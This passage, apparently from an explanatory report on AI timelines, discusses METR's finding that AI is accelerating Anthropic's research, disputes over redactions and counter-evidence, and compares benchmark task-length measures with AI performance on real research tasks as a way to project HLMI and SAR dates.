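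According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. He said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He also noted METR's judgment that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

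Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the report. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report from August and thought the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", which readers also have to take on trust.

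METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its work, but it depends on them for access. Mother Jones notes that Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project. The co-author declined, and METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position would have to step aside.

METR gave reasons why the estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the project and wasn't confident in that conclusion.

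Other evidence makes it doubtful that the whole field has sped up as much. In November, OpenAI published research that found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. That conflicts with METR's 80% unless Anthropic's internal data differ greatly from the public record, which outsiders can't check because of the redactions.

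The acceleration could make the survey's dates much earlier. The 2024 wave's HLMI date was 2042, about 17 years after the acceleration began. If respondents had expected progress to continue at its earlier pace, and the whole field instead moved twice as fast, the wait would shrink to eight and a half years and HLMI would come in 2034. METR's range gives 2031 to 2038. The same doubling would move FAOL from 2098 to about 2062. A lasting, general doubling would therefore close about half of the 15-year gap between the AI Futures Project's SAR date and the HLMI date, or less if respondents had already allowed for some acceleration.

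Model dates have not been much steadier than survey dates, moving by years in both directions within twelve months. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project postponed its date for its coding milestone by almost five years. Lifland then moved his date for SAR earlier by about three years in response to METR's report.

### How AI does on real research tasks

Naam thinks the benchmarks behind the early dates are badly misleading about what AI can do in actual research. In September 2026 OpenAI published month-by-month figures on how often its AI succeeded at real tasks inside the company, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI updated its figures in November with more detail and a new method.

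At 80% reliability, the AI systems could handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to 16 minutes because some failures came from faulty tools or from researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks. On METR's benchmark, the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was four hours.

Forecasters often fill the gaps in METR's data with the ECI, using the rule that each five-point rise doubles the length of task AI can do at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this rule overstates the real length 33-fold for OpenAI's models and 41-fold for Google's, which implies estimates of about nine and six hours respectively. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

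METR and the scenario's writers knew a gap was likely. METR measures a task's length by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who already knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference in speed leaves a three- to fourfold gap, or about two doublings. At one doubling every four months, real research would trail the adjusted benchmark by only about eight months.

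Naam's more serious claim is that between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could do grew far more slowly than either the benchmark or the scenario implied. If he is right, the lag grows every month. But this record covers only four months at one company, and OpenAI changed its method during that time. Researchers may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate.

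His data and METR's can both be right, because they measure different things. A researcher who splits a project into ten-minute pieces and checks each one can work much faster with an AI that would fail if left alone for a day. METR reported that Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from this kind of assistance. SAR, however, requires AI to do the research without people, so the length of real task that AI can finish alone is the more relevant measure.

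The date then depends heavily on the growth rate. Task length must double a little over nine times to go from 16 minutes to a month of working time, about 167 hours. At one doubling every four months, AI could do month-long research tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2029, which is later than the AI Futures Project's date for SAR. If task length doubled only once a year, the date would be early 2036, just six years before the survey's latest date for HLMI.
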